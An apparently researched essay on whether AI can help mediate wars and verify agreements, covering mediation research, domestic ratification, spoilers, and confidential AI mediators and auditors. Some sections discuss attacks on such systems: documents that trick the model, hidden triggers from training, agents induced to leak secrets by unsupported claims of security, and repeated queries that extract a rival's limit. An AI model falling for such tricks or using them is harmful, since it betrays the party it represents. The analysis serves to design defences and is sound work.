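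The need for human mediation has grown. In Deely's report, Svensson counts 61 active conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since records began after the Second World War. About 128,400 people died in battle that year, nearly 60 per cent of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Yet parties are signing fewer peace agreements and ceasefires, and mediators are starting fewer negotiations.

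Svensson concludes that mediation has become less effective, mainly because wars have become harder to mediate. Foreign governments join more civil wars, so the fighters can shift some of the burden to them and more parties can block a deal. The great powers are also too divided to support UN mediators by jointly pressuring the warring parties. Conciliation Resources' *Diversified mediators mandates and ambitions* notes that impartial mediators often have to rely on powerful states for leverage. Svensson adds that more wars now involve Islamist armed groups, which governments often list as terrorists, making contact with them legally difficult. Finally, nationalist leaders in several major powers are hostile to compromise and to international institutions.

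These figures don't prove that mediators have become worse, because equally skilled mediators will produce fewer agreements if wars are harder to settle. In the same way, the mediators in the imaginary example looked harmful because they took the hard cases.

It is still unclear whether mediators have become less willing or the parties less interested. The University of Gothenburg's *Why is mediation in armed conflict declining* describes a current research project on this question. Svensson doubts that a shortage of mediators explains the decline, since Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, China, Brazil and the Vatican, among others, have offered to help in Ukraine. AI could make mediation much cheaper, but that would do little for a war that already has more would-be mediators than willing parties. It might help more in neglected conflicts. PRIO found that many of these had no mediator, while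 conflicts in Europe and the Middle East attracted the most attention.

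## Can agreement in a small group move the leaders and publics who decide?

AI could make mediation cheap enough for far more people to take part. When supporters of AI mediation talk of scaling it up, they may mean involving more people or giving the group's conclusions more power over what governments and armed factions do. AI clearly helps to involve more people, since a language model can read thousands of opinions in minutes, but it is much less clear that it gives their conclusions more power.

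AI mediation could occasionally decide a vote if it reached enough people. Suppose 13 million people vote on a peace deal, AI mediation has reached 130,000 of them, and a quarter of those switch from No to Yes. That would close a gap of 65,000 votes, or half a percentage point. Colombia's voters rejected a peace deal in 2016 by about 54,000 votes, so a shift of that size would have reversed the result. But a quarter is a generous assumption, most votes aren't that close, and most wars don't end with a vote. Usually a few people reach an understanding and then have to persuade those in charge, a problem diplomats and psychologists were working on long before language models existed.

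### Kelman's workshops

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent more than three decades bringing influential Israelis and Palestinians together in private. Kelman (2010), in *Interactive Problem Solving*, describes a typical problem-solving workshop, in which three to six people from each side met with about three facilitators. The participants included members of parliament, former ministers and officers, journalists and academics. Nearly all were close to the political mainstream, and very few were serving officials. Each side first met alone with the facilitators for four or five hours, and then the two sides met together for two and a half days.

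The joint meeting followed a set order:

1. The two sides exchanged information about the situation in their communities.
2. Each explained the needs and fears that a solution would have to address.
3. They looked together for solutions that would meet both sets of needs.
4. They discussed the political constraints that would make those solutions difficult at home.
5. They looked for ways around the constraints.

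The facilitators set the agenda and enforced the rules but proposed no solutions. The workshops had no audience and were not recorded, and nobody could later quote anyone else. Unlike users of the Habermas Machine, participants were not expected to agree on anything. Kelman counted a workshop as a success if participants left understanding the other side and their own priorities better. One exception was a working group that met from 1994 to 1999 to write joint papers on the hardest issues in the peace talks.

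Kelman compared the workshop to a carpenter's, where people make products for export. The products were ideas meant for the two societies and their negotiators.

### Going home

The difficulty of getting those ideas from the workshop into politics is known as the transfer problem. A participant may come to see the enemy differently, then return to a family, a party and a newspaper that have not changed, a step practitioners call "re-entry". Caucasus Edition's *'Outcast' or The Problem of Re-entry* (2010) discusses a 12-day workshop for Armenians and Azerbaijanis on Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory their countries were fighting over. One Azerbaijani participant went through hesitation, frustration and anger before becoming friends with an Armenian. Azerbaijan settled the dispute by force in 2020 and 2023.

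Kelman and Cohen, in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (1976), recognised that the conditions that help people change may conflict with the conditions for passing the change on. A serving minister could take a new idea straight to the cabinet but can't safely think aloud in front of the enemy. A retired general can, but then has to find a minister who will listen. Similarly, privacy lets people admit that the other side has a point but stops them from showing their own public how they came to think so.

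A larger workshop wouldn't remove this conflict. If software held the same private conversation with 10,000 people, each of them would still face re-entry, though they might find it less lonely.

### What the evaluations found

Some evidence suggests that workshops can have lasting effects on the people who attend them. Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, studied a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka, where the government was in conflict with Tamil separatists. A year later, participants showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than two control groups did. They also gave more money to help poor children from that group, which is better evidence than a questionnaire answer. However, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reports that a programme later tested in a randomised experiment at the University of Colombo may have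 had little effect on attitudes linked to the risk of atrocities, partly because it was short.

Neither result shows whether workshops affect wars. Sri Lanka's civil war resumed in 2006 and ended three years later with the defeat of the Tamil Tigers. It would be unreasonable to blame a four-day workshop for that, or to count the participants' empathy as progress towards a settlement without explaining how one leads to the other. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, complains that organisers rarely explain this. Most say they want to help resolve the conflict, but not what should change on the ground or how. Rouhana also warns that organisers tend to overestimate their own impact.

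Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) conducted the broadest survey of transfer in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*. They identified 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and questioned many of the people who ran them. Of these projects, 51 brought together elites or professionals and 28 worked with ordinary people such as students. All but one of the 39 projects that aimed at a concrete result, such as a proposal for negotiators, involved elites or professionals.

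Organisers usually hoped to influence policy by inviting the right people. Most had only a vague idea of what those people would do afterwards, and few had tried to learn how official decisions were made. They also disagreed about whom to invite. One favoured senior figures, another technical experts with political connections, and a third journalists. Çuhadar and Dayton found that nobody had tested these beliefs. Nearly half of the organisers worried that the same peace-minded people kept attending.

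One Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem went further and lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations. The summit failed, but this is evidence that ideas from a small dialogue can reach official talks, though someone had to take them to the mediators in person. Çuhadar's earlier research on talks about water and Jerusalem suggests that this works only if the ideas reach both sides and the official negotiators are open to outside advice.

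Workshops may also focus on the wrong causes of conflict. When Çuhadar and Dayton asked 39 practitioners about the core causes of the conflict, 35 named psychological ones such as distrust, fear and prejudice. Eight mentioned the imbalance of power or the occupation, and three mentioned power politics. If Powell and Weisiger are right that commitment problems cause many of the worst wars, a workshop could rid its participants of prejudice without removing the main obstacle to peace.

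### The negotiators' other table

Even official negotiators may be unable to deliver what they agree to. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table, while the leader's own legislators, generals, interest groups and voters sit at the other and can block the result. Putnam calls the set of deals these domestic groups would approve a "win-set". An agreement has to fall within the win-sets of both sides.

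Take again the territory for which states A and B would both prefer any split giving A between 50 and 70 per cent to a war. Their negotiators agree on 55 per cent for A, and A's government approves. B's parliament has 100 members, who differ in how much they would let A have:

| Members of B's parliament | Largest share they would let A have |
|---|---|
| 30 | 70% |
| 25 | 60% |
| 45 | 45% |

The deal gets 55 votes. If B needs a simple majority to ratify it, there is peace. If B's constitution requires two-thirds, the deal fails. Any replacement would fail too, because reaching 67 votes would mean winning over some of the 45 hardliners, who would let A have no more than 45 per cent, and A would rather fight than accept that. The bargaining range between the two countries is as wide as before, but B cannot ratify any deal within it.

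Putnam calls this kind of failure involuntary defection. It differs from the commitment problem, in which a government breaks its word because it gains from doing so. Here, B's negotiator may have been sincere. The other side may find it hard to tell which has happened, because a government that has changed its mind can blame its parliament.

Dictators also need support at home for agreements they negotiate abroad. Japan's constitution gave the military a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Britain and Argentina negotiated for years over the Falklands before the war of 1982, and Argentina was often under military rule during that time. One government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons.

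A negotiator can also gain leverage from a parliament that is hard to satisfy. While negotiating the Panama Canal treaty, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the terms. This leverage gives governments a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home, just as the baker and the tenant had reason to misstate their limits. An AI mediator that asked each delegation what its parliament would accept could not assume the answers were true.

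Putnam's main example is more hopeful. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Each policy already had supporters inside its own government, but they had been losing the argument. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and, as Putnam puts it, "let himself be pushed" into it. Foreign pressure would not have been enough without these domestic supporters, who would probably have kept losing if there had been no summit.

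A statement from a citizens' dialogue might work in the same way. It is probably more useful to a minister who already wants to compromise and needs political cover than to one who doesn't, so it is worth finding out, before a dialogue begins, whether such a minister exists.

### People who fight the peace

Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Some spoilers profit from war, but the definition doesn't require it.

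Leaders and parties that break or reject peace agreements can do terrible damage. Jonas Savimbi, the leader of an Angolan rebel movement, signed a peace agreement but went back to war after losing an election in 1992, and about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda, Hutu extremists rejected a peace agreement and in 1994 began a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in under three months. The extremist party that Stedman holds responsible was outside the agreement from the start.

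Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as a share of power or protection for its followers, and may join the peace if that demand is met. A greedy spoiler asks for more when the risks are low and less when they are high. A total spoiler wants all the power and will treat any compromise as a pause in the fighting. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled and threatened to go back to war, but it disarmed and entered parliament after the UN met its costly demands. Similar concessions to a total spoiler would only help it prepare for more fighting.

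Stedman disagrees with Walter, who argues that civil war treaties fail because both sides are afraid to disarm. Stedman thinks fear explains some failures, but that outsiders who assume it explains them all will offer reassurance to people who want victory. It is difficult to tell which leaders are afraid and which want victory, and AI might help by comparing what a leader says in different languages or to different audiences. Outsiders would still need money, troops or police to respond.

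A narrow margin makes a treaty easier for spoilers to defeat. In the example above, with a simple majority required, a bombing that turned five of the 55 supporters against the treaty would defeat it, even if nobody came to think the attackers were right.

### Four agreements

The following cases had very different routes from a small group to a decision:

| Case | Who stood behind it | Route to a decision | Result |
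|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 1993 | Academics at first, then the Israeli government and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) | Signature by both leaderships | Mutual recognition and an interim agreement; the process broke down in 2000 |
| Geneva Initiative, 2003 | Former ministers and other unofficial figures | None | A full peace plan that no government adopted |
| Colombia, 2016 | The government and the FARC guerrillas | A referendum, then Congress | Voters rejected the deal; Congress approved a revised one |
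| Ireland, 2012–2018 | Parliament | Parliament, then binding referendums | Same-sex marriage and legal abortion |

The Oslo channel began as meetings in Norway between Israeli academics and people linked to the PLO, and became official because the Israeli government needed it. Kelman recounts in *The Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process and Its Vicissitudes* (2007) that formal talks in Washington had stalled, and that Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister in 1992, slowly and reluctantly concluded that he would have to deal with the PLO itself. Kelman thinks that years of unofficial contacts, including his own workshops, had helped both sides see that they had someone to negotiate with. This is plausible, but he was judging his own work, and he also credits war, the Palestinian uprising and outside powers.

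Yossi Beilin oversaw the Oslo channel in 1993 as Israel's deputy foreign minister. Ten years later, out of government, he led the Israeli side of the Geneva Initiative. The Geneva text was much more complete than the Oslo one, but Prime Minister Ariel Sharon opposed it and the second Palestinian uprising was under way. According to Çuhadar and Dayton, Geneva's organisers turned to building public support because they had no official support. Drafting skill is therefore unlikely to explain why only the Oslo text became policy.

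Oslo's vagueness probably helped it too. The agreement postponed decisions on Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders, all of which the Geneva text tried to settle. Kelman argues that failing to commit to a final outcome later hurt the process, because both sides kept other options in reserve and grew more fearful as the hard decisions approached. Opponents also had time to organise. Extremists on both sides killed civilians, and in October 1995 Israel's parliament approved a second agreement by only 61 votes to 59. A month later, an Israeli who opposed the process assassinated Rabin.

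Unlike Geneva, Colombia's peace process had four years of official talks, a signed agreement and a date for a decision. On 2 October 2016, 50.2 per cent of voters rejected the agreement, on a turnout of under 38 per cent. Many opponents objected to light sentences for guerrillas who confessed to crimes and to guaranteed seats in Congress for the FARC's new party. The negotiators revised the text within weeks, and the government sent it to Congress rather than back to voters. Congress approved it, and most FARC fighters disarmed in 2017, although dissident factions and another guerrilla group fought on. Going through Congress saved the deal but made it somewhat less legitimate to people who thought they had already voted it down.

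In Ireland, parliament set up the groups itself. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair voted by 79 per cent for same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62 per cent of voters approved it two years later. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended replacing the constitution's ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to repeal the ban in 2018. Both groups had an audience for their conclusions because politicians had asked for them and Ireland can amend its constitution only by referendum.

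Even a good route from a small group to a public vote doesn't guarantee approval. The same convention also supported a lower minimum age for presidents, which 73 per cent of voters rejected. In 2024, voters heavily defeated two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording. Ireland also had no armed party that could respond to losing a vote with violence, so it is better evidence of how a small group's work can lead to a decision than of how it can end a war.

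### What AI could change

Software might have been most useful in Colombia. Polls had predicted a comfortable victory for Yes, so the government may not have seen how much trouble particular clauses would cause. In a large collective dialogue during the talks, likely opponents could have said which terms they could not accept and which changes would win them over. The negotiators made many changes after losing the vote, and some might have been possible before it.

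This would work only if opponents of the peace process took part. People who consider the process treason won't usually volunteer for a dialogue about it, although a short, anonymous exchange by phone is easier to join than a weekend meeting with the other side. Simulating them with language models would be cheaper but riskier. On the HABERMOLT website, AI representatives produced suspiciously similar opinions, and a negotiator who relied on such a simulation could badly overestimate a win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home.

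AI could also help with re-entry, when participants return to their own side. They could use it to practice answering hard questions from that side, or to work out which parts of an agreement their party could defend. It could also keep a group in touch between meetings, over many years and at little cost.

None of this would have made Sharon want the Geneva text or brought it to a vote in parliament. The five demands that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed on in 2024 also had no route to a leader's support or a parliamentary vote. Official sponsors, good timing and a binding decision have to come from people with authority. The best use of a mediation budget may sometimes be to get a minister to promise, before anyone uses the software, to respond to the outcome.

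### Would outsiders accept what AI helped to write?

An agreement also has to satisfy people who had no part in making it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of people who used AI-supported systems for group decisions, offers some encouragement. Participants' willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. They wanted to see how people had voted, to read why a proposal had passed or failed, and to know that someone had vetted the process. But at least one participant judged legitimacy by the outcome, saying, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

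However, these people had taken part, and they had not recently lost a war or a homeland. Their wish for openness also conflicts with Kelman's rules, which forbid telling outsiders who said what. A mediator could publish the reasons for an agreement and the vote totals on each side without naming anyone. That might satisfy some outsiders, but a suspicious public would still have to trust whoever counted the votes.

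A German survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join discussions run by AI. This reluctance was weaker among people who expected AI to benefit society and stronger among those who saw it as a risk, which suggests that suspicion of AI mediation would also vary. If those attitudes came to follow party lines, opponents of a treaty could campaign against the use of AI instead of the treaty's terms. In a close vote, a few converts could be enough to defeat it. If 50.4 per cent of voters supported a treaty and one in a hundred of those supporters changed sides because AI had helped to draft it, support would fall to 49.9 per cent.

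Neither study measured whether outsiders would accept an agreement reached with AI's help if it required sacrifices. Researchers could test this in a divided society by showing people the same peace terms and varying what they are told about who endorsed the terms, whether AI helped, and whether there would be a binding vote. The most useful answers would come from people who disliked the terms, because they would have to accept an outcome they opposed.

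## Could AI mediators solve the problems of secrecy, verification and broken promises?

The operators of an AI mediator could erase its memory, which is impossible with a human mediator. The AI could therefore read both sides' secrets, report only a result they had agreed on in advance, and then be deleted along with everything it had read.

In 1904, Japan could not correct Russia's overconfidence without revealing its war plan. An AI mediator might have helped if both governments had trusted it to read their military records, report to each side only that the odds were about even, and then erase itself. Russia would have had a reason to offer better terms, and Japan would have kept its plan secret.

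Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of designs from 2026, describes how a negotiation of this kind might run:

1. Each party explains its aims to an AI delegate of its own, which asks about anything unclear.
2. The delegates, or the parties themselves, speak privately to a neutral mediating system.
3. The mediator looks for deals that every side would think well of, without passing on what it has heard.
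4. The delegates bring a proposal back to their own side and explain the trade-offs.

Forethought accepts that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies. It hopes that designers can make such lies hard to calculate or rarely worthwhile. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not exist yet.

### An agreement that deletes itself

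*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models a similar arrangement for selling inventions. Investors won't pay for an idea they haven't seen, but once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. The paper's example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. He revealed his clock to claim a prize, then spent decades fighting officials who kept changing the conditions.

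Their solution relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that runs an approved program and hides its data even from the computer's owner. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed certificate showing which program is running. The sale would go as follows:

1. The investor gives an AI agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives another agent the design.
2. Inside the sealed environment, the investor's agent inspects the design as closely as it likes.
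3. The two agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the investor receives the design and the inventor receives the money. If either refuses, the program deletes everything.

Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help, and the inventor could make $400,000 from it alone. In the model, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor gets $300,000. Without the sealed environment, the inventor would keep the invention secret and make only $400,000.

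No hardware is perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues would divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider has a chance p of exposing the theft by leaving traces, and each would then pay a penalty C, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than:

k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

With three providers, a 50 per cent chance of detection at each, and a penalty of $10 million, a secret worth up to $210 million is safe. That may be enough for most inventions. It is less reassuring for war plans, because a fine will not deter a provider whose own government orders it to reveal the secret.

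Deleting the secret also does little good if the answer reveals too much. Stephenson and colleagues point out that merely confirming the Manhattan Project's first controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. In 1904, Russia would have learned from an honest report of even odds that it had underestimated the Japanese army, and might have sent reinforcements instead of making concessions.

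### Would AI agents speak freely?

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested the arrangement in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may betray them. They expected AI players to form more alliances if failed negotiations left no trace, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones and sent fewer messages. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models could not tell a secure environment from an insecure one.

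In a test of this, ten models played an inventor's agent replying to an investor's questions, 2,000 times in all. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent had to go on | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment was not secure | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was secure | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a security check that passed | 0.47 |
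| The same statement, and a security check that failed | 0.09 |

A failed security check made every model more guarded. A successful one hardly changed average disclosure, because seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The checks were simulated and no model ran in a sealed environment, so the experiment shows only how models respond to what they read about security.

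Telling agents that the environment was secure, without offering any evidence, increased disclosure by nearly half. A government could therefore try to obtain a rival's secrets by telling the rival's agent the same thing. Developers can probably train agents to insist on a valid certificate, but they would have to do so before anyone used those agents to negotiate over weapons.

### Finding a limit in seven questions

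Even if the mediator's memory is erased, the parties keep what they learned from its answers. Suppose state A wants state B to pull its artillery back from their border. A needs at least 30 km, and B would accept up to 45 km. Each gives its figure to a mediator that says only whether the figures allow a deal. If both are honest, the answer is yes, and A learns only that B's limit is at least 30 km.

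But A could keep coming back with false figures. If it knows that B's limit is somewhere between 0 and 128 km, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining interval each time:

| Question | Minimum that A claims | Room for a deal? | Where B's limit must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 km | No | 0–64 km |
| 2 | 32 km | Yes | 32–64 km |
| 3 | 48 km | No | 32–48 km |
| 4 | 40 km | Yes | 40–48 km |
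| 5 | 44 km | Yes | 44–48 km |
| 6 | 46 km | No | 44–46 km |
| 7 | 45 km | Yes | 45–46 km |

Each question halves the interval, so seven questions narrow it to 1/128 of its original width, or 1 km. A can now demand 45 km and refuse to move.

A mediator that also suggests terms may reveal the limit even faster. If it always splits the difference and proposes 37.5 km after A reports 30, A can work out that B reported 45. Choosing a random distance between the two limits would hide B's figure better.

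The simplest protection is to let each side submit one sealed figure and refuse any revision for a set period, such as six months. A would then risk missing a good agreement by exaggerating. The parties could also agree that a "yes" binds them to whatever the mediator picks between their two figures, which would stop A from testing the other side's limit with a figure lower than A could accept. But that would turn the mediator into an arbitrator, and few governments would let a machine commit their army in advance. If the mediator gave some wrong answers at random, A would learn the limit more slowly, but it could repeat each question and take the most common answer.

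A limit on questions also conflicts with erasure, because a mediator whose memory is erased after every session has no record that A has already asked six times. Someone has to keep a count outside the mediator, where both sides can see it, and watch for allies who ask on A's behalf.

Asking too few questions can also be a problem. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns only that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol. The buyer pays for it, expecting a forklift, and receives an elephant. A government allowed only three yes-or-no questions about a rival's missiles could be misled in the same way, with more serious consequences.

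### What both governments would have to trust

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the general idea of using a model as a trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its exact instructions, and the allowed inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data dangerously. The model reads the company's code and can output only "yes" or "no".

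Cryptographers can already do simple versions of this without trusting anyone. Two millionaires, for instance, can find out which of them is richer without revealing how much either has, and mathematics guarantees the secrecy. But such methods need a precisely defined calculation, and no formula can tell a government whether a withdrawal plan would leave its capital exposed. A language model can attempt that question, at the cost of the guarantee. Each government would then have to trust several things at once:

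| Object of trust | What could go wrong | Partial safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It misjudges the evidence, or one side's documents contain text that tricks it | Both sides test it and restrict its outputs |
| Its training | The developer has hidden a bias or a secret trigger in it | Both sides inspect the training or repeat part of it |
| The hardware | A flaw, or the timing and power use of the chip, reveals secrets | Several providers each hold part of the secret, and operators cut the power after each session |
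| The host country | Its security services copy the data or seize the machine | Inspectors from both sides guard a site in a third country |
| The inputs | A government submits false records | The mediator compares them with satellite images, inspections and interviews |

Models have improved faster than the other items on this list. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a simple colouring puzzle, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. Current models prove research-level theorems. The hardware was less ready. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues noted that the sealed environments on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips did not keep data in memory confidential or guarantee that it would be deleted afterwards.

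False inputs are the hardest problem because progress on the other four does not help solve it. If a general hands over forged records, even an honest model running on perfect hardware will produce a wrong answer with a valid certificate.

### Why accept a rival's model?

China would be unlikely to show its war plans to an American model, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese one. The most obvious answer is an open model, whose internal numbers anyone can download and examine. Shumailov and colleagues think certifying a model in a sealed environment practically requires the model to be open. But an open model lets each side practise on a private copy until it finds wording that tricks the mediator, and the side with better engineers will probably find more of it. Examining the numbers also doesn't reliably show whether a model has a hidden trigger.

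Two governments could build the model that inspects their secrets together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a jointly built "evaluations bot" that would test one country's AI systems and report only conclusions that reveal nothing sensitive. They guess that such AI reviewers would take one to four years to develop, and warn that models capable enough for some tasks might not be trustworthy. To check the hardware, Shumailov and colleagues imagine X-raying the chip that runs the model to compare it with its blueprints, then running it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Each government could also bring its own model and accept only conclusions on which the two models agreed. That would protect both governments from a biased verdict, but each would still have to let the other's model read its secrets.

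*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, so that neither has to rely on the other's checks. Both would also use satellites and other remote sensing, and promise not to interfere with each other's, in language borrowed from a Cold War missile treaty. Independent checks suit two powers that distrust each other, but satellites can't show what a computer is calculating.

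### A monitor cannot punish

Forethought's design for confidential monitoring applies the same idea after a deal. Suppose A and B have agreed to keep artillery 40 km from the border:

1. They jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether B has moved any guns forward.
2. The auditor reads all of B's relevant records and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. It reports its conclusions to both sides, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it.
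4. The operators delete B's data.

Forethought considers this technically difficult because the most useful versions would need to be very reliable. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

Better monitoring reduces the punishment needed to deter cheating, but some punishment is still necessary. If a state gains G when it cheats undetected and loses L when caught, and the chance of detection is d, cheating stops paying when:

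L > G × (1 − d) / d

If G is 10 and the monitor catches half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 10 to deter cheating. If the monitor catches 90 per cent, a penalty of just over 1.1 is enough. But if nobody will impose a penalty, a party can still expect to gain from cheating unless the monitor catches every violation.

Forethought's proposed AI arbitrator could impose some penalties itself. It would read the contract, collect evidence, compare judgments of the case from different viewpoints, and explain its decision. It could then release money the parties had deposited beforehand, and either party could pay for a fuller review or a human one. Two governments could each deposit $5 billion, but a government that expected to gain more than that by cheating would give up the deposit. Forethought also notes that AI systems can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about physical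 events. Many ceasefire disputes involve such evidence, with each side having its own video of who fired first.

Another design, structured transparency, is meant for a country's own institutions. An AI system would have continuous access to an institution's internal records, compare them with its public claims, and report mismatches without releasing the records. Forethought believes the basic function could be fairly reliable today if the institution cooperates, but much less so if it falsifies the records it supplies. A parliament might use such a system to learn whether the government's public case for war matched its intelligence, which would constrain leaders who suffer little from war themselves.

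Monitoring alone does not help a state that expects its rival to overtake it. In the earlier example of a declining state that attacks while it still can, neither side has any secrets, and the declining state would learn from a perfect monitor only how fast it was losing ground. Verification could help if the agreement limited the rival's growth, because a slower shift in power may make peace possible. The monitor would have to find violations early. If a secret programme needs 12 months to produce a decisive lead and the monitor finds it after three, the other side has nine months to respond.

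### Verifying limits on AI

Advances in AI could shift power this quickly, and engineers are now building tools to verify limits on AI development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns of an AI arms race and suggests that trusted, confidential ways to check claims about advanced AI could reduce the risk of escalation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the usual objection, that countries would refuse any monitoring that leaked trade secrets.

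Some checks need little access to secrets. Scher and Thiergart analysed a limit on the data connections between groups of AI chips, which inspectors could verify by checking the cables without reading any code. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions mostly send and receive text. Taking Meta's Llama 3.1 as their example, they calculated that a group of 128 chips would send 131 gigabytes a second during training but need only about 85 kilobytes a second to answer questions. Methods that spread training across distant machines might cut the training figure to 13 megabytes a second, but a cap of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow training about a hundredfold without hindering ordinary text use.

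Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers only as an illustration, and advances in training methods could make the cap useless. Loading the model through such a connection would also take 75 days, so operators would occasionally need faster access.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows methods from nuclear inspectors, including tamper-evident cameras and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. Inspectors would struggle to find AI training spread across many small sites. Whistleblowers might still expose it, because it would probably involve many accomplices.

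A more precise method is recomputation. A data centre's operator declares what work its chips have done, and a verifier reruns a random sample of that work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the declared jobs are false, rerunning 300 randomly chosen jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method cannot check chips that the country never declared, so the verifier also has to know where the chips are.

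By the second half of 2026, this work was being piloted. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that the hardware engineering firm is building a recomputation system on a rack of H200 chips, with devices that copy the network traffic. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. These are the builders' own descriptions, and the Amodo article includes no results. The recomputation pilot compares one calculation with another and does not depend on an AI's judgment, so it is easier for rivals to accept than a mediator that reads their plans and forms an opinion.

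Diplomacy has moved more slowly. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel, like the line that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up, lets the two governments talk but not verify what they are told. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discussed verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing, and suggested that the two countries develop them in ways both could trust.

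David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause AI training today would therefore probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted uses, so both governments would give up less by signing.

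## How are negotiators using AI now, and how good is its advice?

Some negotiators already use ordinary AI models to prepare for talks. On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special envoy for economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists that AI certainly helps with this. *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, quotes him as saying that the user loads information into a model, asks what an agreement would look like, and then asks how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. Dmitriev said that Russian models could help to prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but that people must always check the output.

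Dmitriev's remarks in that report don't mention Ukraine, but Ukrainian media took him to mean a peace deal with their country, as 24 Канал did in *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026). It is also unclear which model he uses, though АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) notes that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI.

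### Help for one side

Dmitriev was describing negotiation support rather than mediation, because the model is used to help only Russia. Such support can still make peace more likely if it helps a government understand what it really needs or what its opponent could never accept. Dmitriev's second question may instead make peace less likely.

Suppose A and B would both rather split the territory than fight, as long as A gets between 50 and 70 per cent. A's model drafts a treaty that gives A 60 per cent. A asks for a version closer to its own position and gets 68 per cent, which B would still accept. A asks again and gets a draft that gives it 75 per cent, which is worthless because B would now rather fight than sign. The model could warn A only if it had a roughly accurate estimate of B's limit, which B has good reason to hide.

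Dmitriev gave no example of a clause or proposal that came from a model, so outsiders can't judge whether the advice was good. Other governments may be doing the same thing without talking about it. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to conceal how they use AI in diplomacy, and their suppliers have commercial ones. The UN and CMI have been more open about using AI to sort and summarise what civilians tell them, but that is different from advising a negotiator on terms.

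### Drafting a peace from 333 others

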